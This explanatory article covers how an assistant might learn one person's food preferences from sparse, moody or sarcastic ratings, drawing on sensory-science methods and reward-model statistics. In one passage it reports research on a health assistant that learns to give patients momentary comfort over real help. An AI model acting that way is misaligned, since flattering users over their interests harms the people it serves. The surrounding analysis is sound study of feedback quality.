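# Learning one person's preferences from sparse, sarcastic and inconsistent feedback

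## What a single rating contains

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, ratings and remarks. Developers have mostly applied it to large groups, where individual quirks tend to average out. An assistant that adapts to a single user has only a few ratings and remarks to learn from, and these depend on the user's mood, manners and sense of humour as well as on the quality of the assistant's output. Sensory scientists, who measure how people perceive and enjoy food, have long worked with judgments of this kind, and much of what they know applies here.

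Suppose an assistant suggests dinner recipes to one woman. On Monday she gives a mushroom risotto 6 out of 9 because it was mediocre. On Thursday she gives a fish stew 6 out of 9 because she had a dreadful day; on an ordinary evening she would have given it an 8. On Saturday the assistant suggests lentils for the third time that week, and she sarcastically types "wonderful, lentils again". An assistant that took this feedback at face value would wrongly conclude that she likes the risotto and the stew equally and wants more lentils.

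### Liking, preference and the reward model

Liking is how much pleasure or satisfaction a person gets from an item at a given time. Preference is a person's tendency to choose one item over another. A rating is a report of liking on a scale, and it can be inaccurate. On the nine-point scale that food researchers often use, a 6 means "like slightly".

Liking and preference are different, though everyday speech treats them as the same. The *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026), from the international standards body ASTM, tells researchers to distinguish them, because a person may choose one product over another while liking both, or neither. The woman may reliably pick risotto over lentils and still be tired of risotto. The review *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* also notes that a taster's choice doesn't show how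 much she liked or disliked the product she picked.

AI developers usually start from choices. They show people two outputs, record which one each person picks, and fit a reward model: a model that scores an AI system's outputs by how much it predicts people will like them. The link between scores and choices is generally the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A over B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

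Suppose the risotto has a score of 2 and the lentils a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that she will choose the risotto on about 73 evenings in 100. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when the gap is 3. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An occasional vote for the lentils does no harm, since the model already gives that choice some probability.

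The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 percent chance of choosing the higher-scored dish as scores of 2 and 1. A reward model fitted to choices alone therefore cannot separate a user who loves both dishes from one who merely tolerates them, the distinction ASTM wants researchers to preserve.

### The rating equation

For ratings, a simple sum keeps the ingredients apart:

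y = a + b·u(x, t) + m(t) + r(s) + e

Here y is the rating the person gives. The table gives invented values of the other symbols for the two dinners rated 6.

| Symbol | Meaning | Risotto, Monday | Stew, Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | the rating she gives to something she feels neutral about | 5 | 5 |
| b | how far her rating moves for each unit of liking | 1 | 1 |
| u(x, t) | her liking of item x at time t, with zero as neutral | +1 | +3 |
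| m(t) | the mood term: the part of the rating that comes from how she feels on that occasion | 0 | −2 |
| r(s) | the relationship term: the part that comes from her feelings or manners towards the source s | 0 | 0 |
| e | error: whatever is left over and follows no pattern | 0 | 0 |
| y | the rating | 6 | 6 |

She could also give the same rating to a dish she felt nothing about if the recipe came from her sister, with 5 for neutrality plus 1 for kindness. By convention, m(t) averages zero over her ordinary days, so a rater who is always grumpy has a low a rather than a permanently negative m(t). Her remark about the lentils cannot go in the table until someone interprets it, because the equation needs a number for y. "Wonderful" might mean a 9 if she was sincere or a 2 if she was sarcastic.

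One rating gives one known quantity and several unknowns, so even careful analysis of Thursday's 6 alone can't recover the 8 behind it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a related point in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He said that one can recognise bias in a single decision but not noise, or random variability, because noise is a statistical property of many judgments. Separating these unknowns takes several ratings that differ in the right ways, such as ratings of the same dish on different days or different dishes on the same day.

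The closest precedent is Koren's (2010) *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, which used more than 100 million film ratings, from one to five stars, by about 480,000 Netflix customers. Its simplest model adds an overall average, the film's general standing and the customer's general severity. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above that and a customer, Joe, rates 0.3 below average, the model predicts that he will give it 3.9. Koren then let each customer's level drift over the years, added a separate adjustment for each day on which the customer rated anything, and let the stretch of the customer's scale vary, which is what b represents here. These changes cut the typical prediction error from 0.9799 stars to 0.9555, close to the 0.9514 of Netflix's own commercial recommender. The model tracked only severity, day and reputation and had no information about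 which kinds of film a person enjoys, so a large part of what people record when they rate things is not personal taste.

The daily adjustment improved accuracy more than the slow drift did, and it is the obvious precursor of m(t). Koren found that the ratings a customer gave on one day tended to cluster around one value, and he offered mood as one possible explanation. The ratings might also have influenced each other, or a different member of the household might have been giving them. Similarly, if the recipe assistant gets a run of low scores on Thursday, that is evidence that something was different that day, but calling it mood is a guess until other evidence supports it. Koren also had far more data, with an average of 208 ratings per customer spread over some 40 days. His model has no r(s), perhaps because people rating a film don't worry about hurting anyone's feelings.

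The equation is a first approximation, and some later evidence does not fit it well. It assumes that a bad day lowers the rating of every dish by the same amount, but a bad day may ruin an ambitious curry and improve macaroni cheese. It also treats a and b as fixed, yet Koren points out that a customer who once used three stars for "neutral" may later use them for "dissatisfied". Koster (2003), in *The psychology of food choice*, counts among the common fallacies of food research three ideas that would make the equation work better if they were true: that people are consistent, that they choose rationally, and that objectively measurable variables can characterise a situation.

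Whether mood simply adds to a rating has a practical consequence. If it does, asking the woman to compare two dishes at one sitting removes most of the trouble. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

y(A) − y(B) = b·[u(A, t) − u(B, t)] + (e(A) − e(B)),

and a and m(t) have gone. So has r(s), provided both recipes came from the same source. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's state can change which of two answers wins. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model the scores themselves depend on the state, and they suggest that people who rate AI outputs under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. A comparison would then carry the mood along with it. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured the effect in the data that train reward models.

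### What averaging can and cannot repair

Four different problems can produce the same untidy log, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest problem is having too few judgments. If the woman has rated three dinners and none contained aubergine, the assistant cannot tell whether she likes aubergine, even if all three ratings were accurate. Random error is scatter around a stable opinion. She might rate the same stew 8, 7, 8 and 9 on four comparable evenings, for no lasting reason. Systematic distortion pushes ratings in one direction. She might open the app only when she is exhausted, or always add a point for her sister. Sometimes she has no preference to find. Asked to choose between two brands of tinned tomatoes, she might tap one only because the screen requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

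Averaging reduces random error. If a single rating is typically off by one point, the average of four independent ratings of the same dish is off by about half a point, and the average of sixteen by a quarter. Averaging does not reduce the relationship term. If she adds one point out of kindness to every rating, the average is also one point too high. The effects of mood cancel out if good and bad evenings come independently and balance around her ordinary state. But if one rating in five comes from a bad evening that lowers it by 1.5 points, and no unusually good evenings compensate, the long-run average is 0.3 points too low.

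Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same calculation for choices. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the judgments come from raters in a shifted state that raises their probability of choosing one answer by 0.15. The overall probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and a Bradley-Terry model that fits the data perfectly gives that answer a score advantage of about 0.12. More data of the same sort would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting its error.

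Their paper also shows that judgments made in shared circumstances provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. When judgments come in clusters of n, with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the effective number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A thousand raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1, count as about 48 independent raters. The formula also applies to a single user who rates ten old recipes in one sitting. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 among them, the ten ratings would count as fewer than two independent ones.

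An average of ratings can look informative even when the person has no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale. The mean is 53, which doesn't reflect any preference the person holds. The researchers argue that averaging recovers a signal only when people share an understanding of what they are judging, hold lasting views, and answer a question that captures those views without distorting them. Clear differences in quality between two answers plausibly meet those conditions, but matters of value or tone often don't, and people may form opinions about them on the spot from whatever stands out.

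The usual remedy for noisy judgments is to ask more people, so that one person's bad day hardly affects the average. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Two-Sample Acceptance and Preference Testing With Consumers* (2015) reports that American consumer-goods companies commonly use 100 to 150 tasters. In its example, 130 people give an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference on the nine-point scale when ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

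Pooling ratings from many people can hide individual preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes two users, one who prefers formal answers and one who prefers casual ones. A reward model fitted to both gives the two styles nearly equal scores and satisfies neither person. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of variation among judges passing sentence: level noise (some judges are harsher overall), occasion noise (the same judge varies from day to day) and pattern noise (judges differ over which cases deserve severity). Pattern noise reflects individual values and tastes, and in many settings it is the largest of the three. A court wants to remove it, but a recipe assistant exists to learn it, and pooling many people's ratings would remove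 it along with the occasion noise.

That leaves averaging one person's own repeated judgments, which are scarce. Lee and colleagues note that participants in PRISM, a widely used collection of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies, average only 5.7 conversations each. Methods for personal reward models therefore use other users' data, but more selectively than a plain average does.

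### What food research offers, and where the comparison stops

A food scientist can serve the same thing twice. If a taster gives a milk a 7 on Tuesday and a 5 on Friday, and both cups came from the same well-kept batch, the change must have come from the taster or the occasion. The scientist can also hide the source. In *Sensory Analysis for Cow Milk Product Development Using High Pressure Processing (HPP)*, panellists tasted one pressure-treated milk and one extended-shelf-life milk, each identified by a three-digit random code. Tasters have no loyalty to a random code, so using one removes most of r(s) from the rating before any statistical analysis. ASTM also recommends balancing the serving order, and warns that hiding the brand is imperfect because heavy users sometimes recognise their own product and rate it higher.

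An assistant's developers can rarely do these things. The assistant seldom gives the same answer twice, and users hardly ever rate the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their datasets partly because the more widely used ones lack such repeats. Even when a user deliberately rates an answer again, she already knows what it contains, unlike someone given a second glass of milk, and she knows who is talking to her.

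The larger difference is in what the judgment is for. Someone developing a milk drink mostly wants to know whether people enjoy it, and the taster is the authority on that. People judge an assistant's answer for truth and usefulness as well as pleasure, and they can't always check whether it is true or useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists people choosing fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels, but neither measures liking more accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns to give patients what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The term u(x, t) stands only for liking. A user in a calm mood can honestly rate a recipe 9 because it is a pleasure to read, even if its roasting time would leave the chicken raw in the middle.

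## How sensory scientists ask people what they like

Food scientists ask people to score foods, rank them or choose between them. For example, a taster might give a milk a 7, put five milks in order, or say which of two she would rather drink. Her score depends partly on how harshly she rates things and on her mood that day. Her choice between two milks depends much less on either, but it doesn't show whether she likes milk.

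### Rating scales

The most widely used hedonic scale has nine points, labelled from "dislike extremely" (1) through a neutral 5 to "like extremely" (9). The taster tries a sample and ticks one of the labels. *Hedonic scaling* (Lim, 2011) traces the scale to 1947, when the Quartermaster Food and Container Institute for the Armed Forces, an American military laboratory, wanted a less cumbersome method than comparing foods two at a time. Its researchers tried different lengths and wordings and introduced the scale in 1952. Peryam and Pilgrim, who described it in 1957, thought it had perhaps been "too immediately successful", because people adopted it before its developers had finished refining it.

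Psychologists at the University of Chicago measured how much liking each phrase on the nine-point scale conveys and found that the steps between phrases were unequal, but nobody changed the scale. A rise from 5 to 6 may therefore represent a different gain in liking from a rise from 8 to 9. Strictly speaking, the answers give only an order, though researchers routinely average them. Tasters also avoid the two end phrases in case something better or worse comes later, so in practice they use only about seven of the nine points. A taster who gives a good stew an 8, for example, has little room to rate a superb one higher.

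Large groups make these faults tolerable, but an assistant with one user can't add more participants. Lim puts the usual requirement at more than 75 responses per sample, and the review *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products* puts it at 60 or more participants.

Labelled magnitude scales base the spacing between phrases on how much liking each one conveys. To build one, researchers ask people to give each phrase a number in proportion to that liking, so a phrase that expresses twice as much gets twice the number. They then print the phrases along a line at those distances, and tasters may mark any point on it. On the labelled hedonic scale, which Lim and colleagues built in 2009, the line runs from −100 to 100 and "like very much" sits at about 44. The top stands for the most liked sensation imaginable, of any kind, which leaves plenty of room above a well-liked food.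 In its developers' tests, this scale separated samples slightly better than the nine-point scale and produced much less crowding at the top. However, tasters need instruction in how to use it. On a similar scale made for food, 50 of 100 tasters at one site and 65 of 100 at another put their marks on the printed labels, in effect using the line as a list of categories.

Whichever scale they use, people rate a sample partly against the samples around it. They like a drink less when they taste it alongside better ones and more when they taste it alongside worse ones. In one experiment that Lim describes, tasters rated soft drinks with different amounts of sugar. When the less sugary drinks appeared more often, tasters rated the same drink as sweeter and preferred a lower concentration of sugar. So after a recipe assistant makes several excellent suggestions, a user may give a decent soup a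 5 when they would have given it a 7 the week before.

### Ranking, best-worst choice and paired preference

In a ranking task, the taster puts several samples in order from least to most preferred. Čad, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *How sweet is too sweet?*, compared ranking with rating scales, using five foods at five levels of sweetness. Ranking separated the levels best, but it doesn't show how close two samples are or whether the taster likes either of them. The researchers therefore moved to "ranking on a scale", in which the taster has all five samples in front of her, can retaste them, and places them on a single line from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". This records both her order of preference and how much she likes each sample.

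This is a sensible compromise, though there is little evidence that it beats ordinary rating. In the first experiment, a different group of only ten people used each method. Lim also reports that an older version, with samples set out along a numbered strip of card, showed no significant advantage over the nine-point scale for liking.

*Best-worst scaling*, by Jaeger, Jørgensen and colleagues, describes best-worst choice, in which the taster only has to pick the sample she likes most and the one she likes least from each set. A product's score is usually the number of times people called it best minus the number of times they called it worst. With four dishes, the two picks settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but the middle two. The method separates products well and people find it easy. However, it requires repeated tasting (21 samples to compare seven products, in one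 common design), and the scores don't show how much people like any product in absolute terms.

In the paired preference test, the simplest method, a person tries two items and says which she prefers. In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews*, 80 people tasted two shops' own-brand nuts, and 52 chose one brand while 28 chose the other. If all 80 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in a hundred tries, so the group as a whole had a preference. The result is much weaker evidence about any individual, because each person gave only one answer, which could have been a guess. Researchers can check for guessing by serving a placebo pair of identical samples.

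Comparing every item with every other also becomes tiring quickly. *Chinese Consumers' Preferences for Attributes of Fresh Milk* points out that n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 10 pairs for five items and 190 for twenty.

### Tracking one person's favourite sweetness

The Monell preference-tracking procedure, named after the Monell Chemical Senses Center in Philadelphia, avoids most of those pairs by using each answer to choose the next question. It is also one of the few standard methods designed to produce a result for one person. The standard version uses sugar water at five strengths: 30, 60, 120, 240 and 360 grams per litre. A test might go like this.

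1. The taster rinses her mouth and tries the 60 and the 240, which lie on either side of the middle. She prefers the 240.
2. After a minute's rest and another rinse, the experimenter pairs the winner with a neighbouring strength, the 120. She prefers the 120.
3. The 120 has now beaten its stronger neighbour, so it meets its weaker one, the 60, and wins again. The series stops when one strength has beaten both neighbours, or when the taster has picked the weakest or the strongest twice in a row.
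4. After a longer break the experimenter runs the whole task again with the order inside each pair reversed. In the first series the weaker cup always came first, and now the stronger one does. This time she settles on the 240.
5. The result is the geometric mean of the two answers, √(120 × 240), or about 170 grams per litre.

The geometric mean suits a ladder on which most rungs double the one below, because it falls halfway between two rungs in proportion.

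The reversal guards against people who choose by position. *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences* gives the example of someone who always takes the solution on the right. Someone who always took the first cup would finish the first series at 30 grams and the second at 360, for a geometric mean of 104, which looks like an ordinary preference for sweetness. Only the gap between the two results would show that she was choosing by position, so an analyst needs to keep both results as well as the mean.

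Most people do better than that. In a version for salt, *The Effects of Acute Sleep Curtailment on Salt Taste Measures* found that more than 80 percent of participants chose the same or a neighbouring concentration both times. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two random picks from five levels would be that close 52 percent of the time.

The shortcut of moving step by step towards the winner also assumes that liking rises to one peak and then falls. Someone who enjoyed both the weakest solution and the 240 could settle on the 240 without ever tasting the weakest. If the range of concentrations is too narrow, people who love sweetness may pick the top level every time, according to *Multiple Dimensions of Sweet Taste Perception Altered after Sleep Curtailment*.

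*Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* (Cheung, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) compared tracking with ratings in the same people. After a training visit, 21 healthy adults each completed four sessions, two in the laboratory and two at home with an experimenter on a video call. In every session they did the tracking task and rated their liking for all five concentrations, twice each, on a 100-point line. They did both tasks with sweetened water and with sweetened vanilla milk. The researchers took the peak of each person's ratings as their "most liked" concentration, to compare with the "most preferred" concentration from tracking.

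The table gives the test-retest correlations between the two sessions in each place. A value of 1 would mean the participants kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

| Drink and place | Rated liking, averaged over the five strengths | Most preferred strength (tracking) | Most liked strength (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, laboratory | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Water, home | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
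| Vanilla milk, laboratory | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Vanilla milk, home | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The correlations for rated liking, 0.64 to 0.72, may overstate how stable people's preferences are. A person who gives everything high marks will probably do so again next week, which raises the correlation even if her liking for particular drinks is unstable. That habit doesn't affect the location of her peak, because adding two points to every rating leaves the peak where it was. Tracking located the favourite more consistently than ratings did in all four rows, although with 21 people the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Results were significantly more repeatable for milk than for water, perhaps because people find it easier to say how they like a familiar drink.

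Cheung and colleagues then divided up the variation in favourite sweetness. Stable differences between people accounted for 51 percent. Whether the drink was water or milk accounted for 11 percent, since people wanted about 130 grams of sugar per litre in water but only about 86 in milk. Whether people did tracking or rating accounted for about 1 percent, and whether they were tested at home or in the laboratory accounted for no measurable variation. Another 22 percent remained unexplained, and the rest came from combinations of factors. For example, people differed in how much more sugar they wanted in water than in milk. When the researchers averaged the two sessions, the favourites from tracking and from ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89.

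This is encouraging for anyone trying to learn one person's taste, because the person mattered far more than the method, and testing at a kitchen table worked as well as testing in a laboratory. But each "most liked" concentration came from ten ratings of drinks that differed only in sugar, and the sessions were fairly close together. Dinner recipes differ in dozens of ways at once, and an assistant may have only three ratings to learn from.

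### Keeping everything but the taste out of the answer

Much of this consistency comes from how the researchers run the tasting. Čad and colleagues took typical precautions. They labelled the samples with random three-digit codes, because "A" and "B" might have encouraged tasters to guess which one was supposed to be better. Tasters sat in individual, odour-free booths under normal lighting, where they couldn't smell other food or see each other's reactions. They ate nothing for at least an hour beforehand, so that they arrived in a similar state. Between samples, they drank water to wash away the last one and took breaks of 30 to 60 seconds to let their tongues recover.

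They also randomised the order of the samples for each participant. This stops one product from always following the sweetest, but it relies on spreading order effects across many people. With only one taster, a single random order leaves any bias from that order in her answers. She has to taste the same pair in both orders, as she does in the Monell procedure. An assistant that shows a user two recipes side by side can do the same by occasionally swapping their positions.

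Codes hide the brand and the price, and Goldstein shows why that matters in *Half-Blind Tasting*. In a pilot experiment at Berkeley, 53 people each watched Goldstein pour two glasses of white wine, one from a bottle with its label and price tag showing and one from a bottle in a paper bag. They said which wine they liked better and how much they would pay for each. Because the two bottles were identical, any consistent difference had to come from the label and the price.

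When the visible bottle cost $5, only 26 percent of tasters preferred it to the same wine from a bottle hidden in a bag, and the average taster would pay $2.19 less for it. When it cost $50, 59 percent preferred it, and the average taster would pay $4.78 more. The 59 percent doesn't differ significantly from an even split, because Goldstein could afford the expensive wine for only 18 people, but the other three results were significant. The tasters couldn't answer "no preference", and none of them asked whether the wines were the same. The design also can't separate the effect of the price tag from that of the label.

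Goldstein also describes a 2008 experiment by Plassmann and colleagues, in which people in a brain scanner drank the same $45 wine and sometimes heard that it cost $5. The price changed both their ratings and the activity in brain areas associated with pleasure, which suggests that they really did enjoy the wine more when they thought it was expensive. In that case the price effect is partly a change in u, the liking itself, rather than just an error to subtract. A winemaker comparing two grapes should still hide the price. But someone choosing a wine for her own dinner will see the label when she drinks it, so a rating given with the label showing may predict her enjoyment better.

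### Correcting for how people use a scale

Precautions during a tasting don't make people use numbers the same way. One person's 5 may be another's 4, and groups differ too. *Disconfirmation of Taste as a Measure of Trust in Brands* notes that Thai respondents use a smaller range of the nine-point scale than Americans do. The offset a and the gain b represent these habits in the rating equation.

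Suppose the woman with the recipe assistant has a neighbour who feels as she does about three dishes, with likings of 0, 2 and 4. The woman's offset is 5 and her gain is 1, so she rates the dishes 5, 7 and 9. The neighbour's offset is 4 and his gain is 0.5, so he rates them 4, 5 and 6.

Centring subtracts each person's average from their ratings, which removes the offsets and leaves −2, 0, 2 for her and −1, 0, 1 for him. Standardising also divides the results by each person's standard deviation, which is 2 for her and 1 for him. Both sets of ratings are then −1, 0, 1, which reflects their identical tastes.

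Standardising would also have given the same scores to people whose tastes were different. Someone who rated the dishes 2, 3 and 4 because she disliked all of them also ends up with −1, 0 and 1, as does someone who rated them 7, 8 and 9 because she enjoyed all of them. Ratings of 5, 5 and 6 and ratings of 5, 5 and 9 both become −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so a dish that was slightly better than the others looks the same as one that was much better. This happens because three ratings provide only three numbers, and estimating their average and spread uses up two of them. If someone rates all three dishes 8, the standard deviation is zero and the standardised scores are undefined.

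Centring alone does less damage, but an average of three ratings is unreliable. If a user's ratings typically vary by 1.5 points from dish to dish, the average of three will typically miss her long-run average by about 0.9. If her first three recipes happen to be excellent, she will look like a generous rater, and centring will wrongly lower those recipes' scores. With so little data, it is safer to start from other users' offset and gain and adjust them gradually as she rates more dishes.

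Even a large number of ratings cannot separate b from u, because the equation contains them only as a product. A person with strong feelings and a small gain gives the same ratings as a person with mild feelings and a large gain. Labelled magnitude scales are meant to solve this by giving everyone the same endpoint, the most liked sensation imaginable, but this assumes that people imagine sensations they would like equally.

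Lim describes a self-adjusting scale, on which each taster must put her favourite sample at one end and her least favourite at the other. This makes everyone use the scale in the same way from the start, but it has the same faults as standardising the ratings afterwards. Studies found that it distorted the distribution of ratings and distinguished between samples less well than the nine-point scale.

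### Ratings against comparisons

Comparing two dishes at one sitting removes the need to estimate the offset. If the woman rates dishes A and B on the same evening, subtracting one rating from the other cancels a, along with any mood that adds equally to both, and leaves b·[u(A) − u(B)] plus random error. On her dreadful Thursday, when every rating fell by two points, a stew worth 8 and lentils worth 5 would have received 6 and 3, still three points apart. If she had rated the stew on Thursday and the lentils on an ordinary Monday, the gap would have shrunk to one point.

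The more her mood varies from day to day, the more this helps, and if her mood never varied, it wouldn't help at all. Suppose random error is typically 1 point per rating and mood typically shifts a day's ratings by 1.5 points, independently from day to day. The difference between two ratings then has a variance of 1² + 1² = 2 if they come from the same evening, and 2 + 1.5² + 1.5² = 6.5 if they come from different evenings. One same-evening pair is therefore as informative as a little more than three pairs from different evenings.

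The subtraction leaves b in place, so the size of the gap still depends on how she uses the scale. It also doesn't remove the effect of a mood that spoils one dish more than another, or of contrast between dishes tasted together. If contrast pushes each rating away from the other by c points for every unit of difference in liking, the gap becomes (b + 2c)·[u(A) − u(B)]. The dish she likes more still gets the higher rating, but the gap is exaggerated.

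A plain choice discards the margin altogether, so a person's habits in using numbers can't affect it. Someone who would rate A a 9 picks A whether they would rate B an 8 or a 2. Choices can reveal the size of a gap only through inconsistency, because people waver more between things they like about equally. The Bradley-Terry model estimates gaps from this inconsistency, so it has trouble with a decisive person. If the woman has chosen the risotto over the lentils every time, widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit, and the estimate grows without limit unless the developer restrains it.

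Forced choices and ratings usually put the same item first, as they did for sweetness, but they can rank the remaining items differently. In *The Hedonext® Method*, people judged olive oils both by forced choice and on the nine-point scale. The same oil came first both ways, but the next three were oils 4, 1 and 6 by choice and oils 6, 1 and 4 by rating. The paper suggests that choices reflect what people would buy, while ratings reflect how much they enjoy the taste.

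More seriously, comparisons don't show how much a person likes either dish. If the woman dislikes both lentils and liver, she will still pick one when an assistant offers only those two, and a model that learns from choices alone will record a success for the lentils. If she had rated them 3, the assistant would have had reason to suggest something else. Since comparisons are better for ordering dishes and ratings are better for showing whether any of them is good enough, an assistant can ask which of two recipes she preferred and then how much she liked that one. It can also offer a dish she has already called neutral, such as plain toast. If she picks the toast over the lentils, the assistant should stop suggesting lentils, even if she always picks them over liver.

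## Testing whether a preference exists and repeats

When an assistant asks someone to choose between two dishes, the person nearly always picks one, even without a preference. Food scientists check for this with placebo pairs, counting how many people claim to prefer one of two identical samples. They also serve the same pair again later to see who makes the same choice.

### Identical samples

In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) served placebo pairs (two identical samples) of potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, along with pairs that differed. Most people reported a preference between the identical samples, even though they could have answered "no preference".

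The researchers also tried the nine-point hedonic scale and a six-point scale that mixed liking with intention to buy. On a scale, a false preference means giving two identical samples different ratings. Both scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than the direct question, and the six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute that to its having fewer categories. With fewer categories, a person whose judgment wavers gives both samples the same rating more often, so a short scale partly hides the inconsistency.

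The best-known figures come from a 1980 cigarette study by Ennis and Collins, described in *Paired Preference Tests* (Zhang, Halim and colleagues, 2016). They posted smokers two cigarettes from the same production run, one from the beginning and one from the end, and asked which had the better flavour, the easier draw, the better aftertaste and so on, and finally which one they preferred. About 40 percent preferred one, 40 percent preferred the other and 20 percent had no preference. The study covered 1,787 people and four brands, and the results were similar for each brand. The earlier questions may have pushed people towards an answer, since it is hard to claim no preference after just saying which cigarette tasted better.

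Other researchers have found different proportions. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave identical samples to more than 2,000 people. When the answer sheet for potato chips had a single "no preference" option, about 30 percent chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet. Offering two or three versions of that option raised the figure to as much as 60 percent. The proportion also varies with culture. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, found that Americans given identical grapefruit juices answered "no preference" 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Japanese participants.

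Sensory scientists mostly blame demand characteristics, which are cues in a test that suggest which answer the researcher expects. Someone who is given two cups and asked which is better will reasonably assume that the cups differ. But some people may be reporting a real experience. One potato chip can be saltier than the next from the same bag, and the second sip of a juice can taste different from the first because the tongue has adapted.

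### Comparing a real pair with a placebo pair

People without a preference often claim one, so researchers need to know how such people would answer before they can interpret a real test. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "identicality norm" for the expected pattern of answers to identical products in a given category.

Suppose the norm is 40 percent for each sample and 20 percent for no preference, as it was for the cigarettes. A hundred people then taste two real soups. Forty-eight prefer A, 48 prefer B and 4 have no preference. A test that compared only the 48 with the other 48 would find nothing. The chi-squared test compares all three counts with the numbers that the norm predicts:

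χ² = (48 − 40)²/40 + (4 − 20)²/20 + (48 − 40)²/40 = 1.6 + 12.8 + 1.6 = 16.

If nobody had a preference, a value this large would turn up about three times in 10,000. Far fewer people than expected said they had no preference. This means many people probably do have a preference, and they disagree about which soup is better. A company that saw only the tie might drop one of the soups and lose half its customers.

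The norm is itself an estimate, which matters when the result is close to the significance threshold. If the soups had split 52 for A, 15 for no preference and 33 for B, χ² would be 6.1, just past the usual threshold of 6.0. But if the 40-20-40 norm came from only 100 other people, the proper calculation treats both sets of results as estimates, and χ² drops to 3.0. Chance would produce a value at least that large 23 percent of the time. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier test gave too many false alarms unless the norm came from a very large sample, and they identified two others that work well with samples of ordinary size.

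Placebo pairs can also show how readily people state a preference. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) combines placebo and real pairs in one model. In Thurstonian models, each tasting leaves an impression that varies at random, and the taster states a preference only if the gap between two impressions exceeds some threshold. The true gap in a placebo pair is zero, so researchers can estimate the threshold from the share of people who answer "no preference". If only 20 percent give that answer, the threshold is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the random gaps, so people state a preference even when their impressions differ very slightly. Researchers can then use the threshold and the answers to the real pair to estimate the true difference.

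A blunter method is to exclude everyone who claims to prefer one of two identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, warn that this leaves far fewer participants. At the rates Hasegawa and colleagues found, a single placebo pair would exclude about three-quarters of the American participants and nine-tenths of the Japanese participants.

An assistant cannot exclude its only user, but it can learn how readily she states a preference. It could repeatedly offer her two wordings of the same recipe, with a "no preference" button. If she picks one of the wordings instead of the button nine times out of ten, then a single choice of risotto over lentils is weak evidence that she prefers risotto, and the assistant needs to see whether she picks it again.

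### Serving the pair again

People who can't tell two products apart choose by chance, and *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) warns that their choices bias the results. Moody, a market researcher at the firm Burke, explains a common remedy using a test in which 250 people chose between two unbranded oatmeals, then chose between the same two again later in the interview. Their choices were as follows:

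| | Chose A the second time | Chose B the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A the first time | 97 | 40 |
| Chose B the first time | 40 | 73 |

Eighty people reversed their choice. If reversals come from guessing, and guessers reverse half the time, there were about 160 guessers, 80 of whom repeated their choice by chance. That leaves 90 people with a real preference, 57 for A and 33 for B.

Researchers often discard the people who reversed and compare the 97 who chose A both times with the 73 who chose B both times. The gap is 24 people, the same as in the first round, when 137 chose A and 113 chose B. But random variation is smaller among 170 people than among 250, so the same gap equals 1.84 standard errors instead of 1.52. In a database of 119 such tests, Moody found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed.

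This gain comes from asking everyone twice, although Moody credits it to removing the inconsistent people. If the analyst keeps all 250 people and scores each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, those who reversed score zero, and the total is again 1.84 standard errors from zero.

Discarding people does more damage when the aim is to measure how strong a preference is, because someone with a real but moderate preference often reverses their choice. The woman whose Bradley-Terry scores for risotto and lentils differ by 1 picks the risotto 73 percent of the time, so she reverses 39 percent of the time if she faces the choice twice. If an assistant deleted every reversed pair, she would have picked risotto both times in 88 percent of the remaining pairs, and the estimated gap between the scores would be 2, double the true one.

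People may reverse their choice for reasons other than guessing. Moody points out that a person who picked A without much conviction may pick B next time to even things up. If so, more than half of the guessers would reverse, and doubling the number of reversals would overestimate how many people were guessing. Someone may also taste the difference clearly but like both products equally. And someone who chose risotto on Monday may choose lentils on Tuesday for variety.

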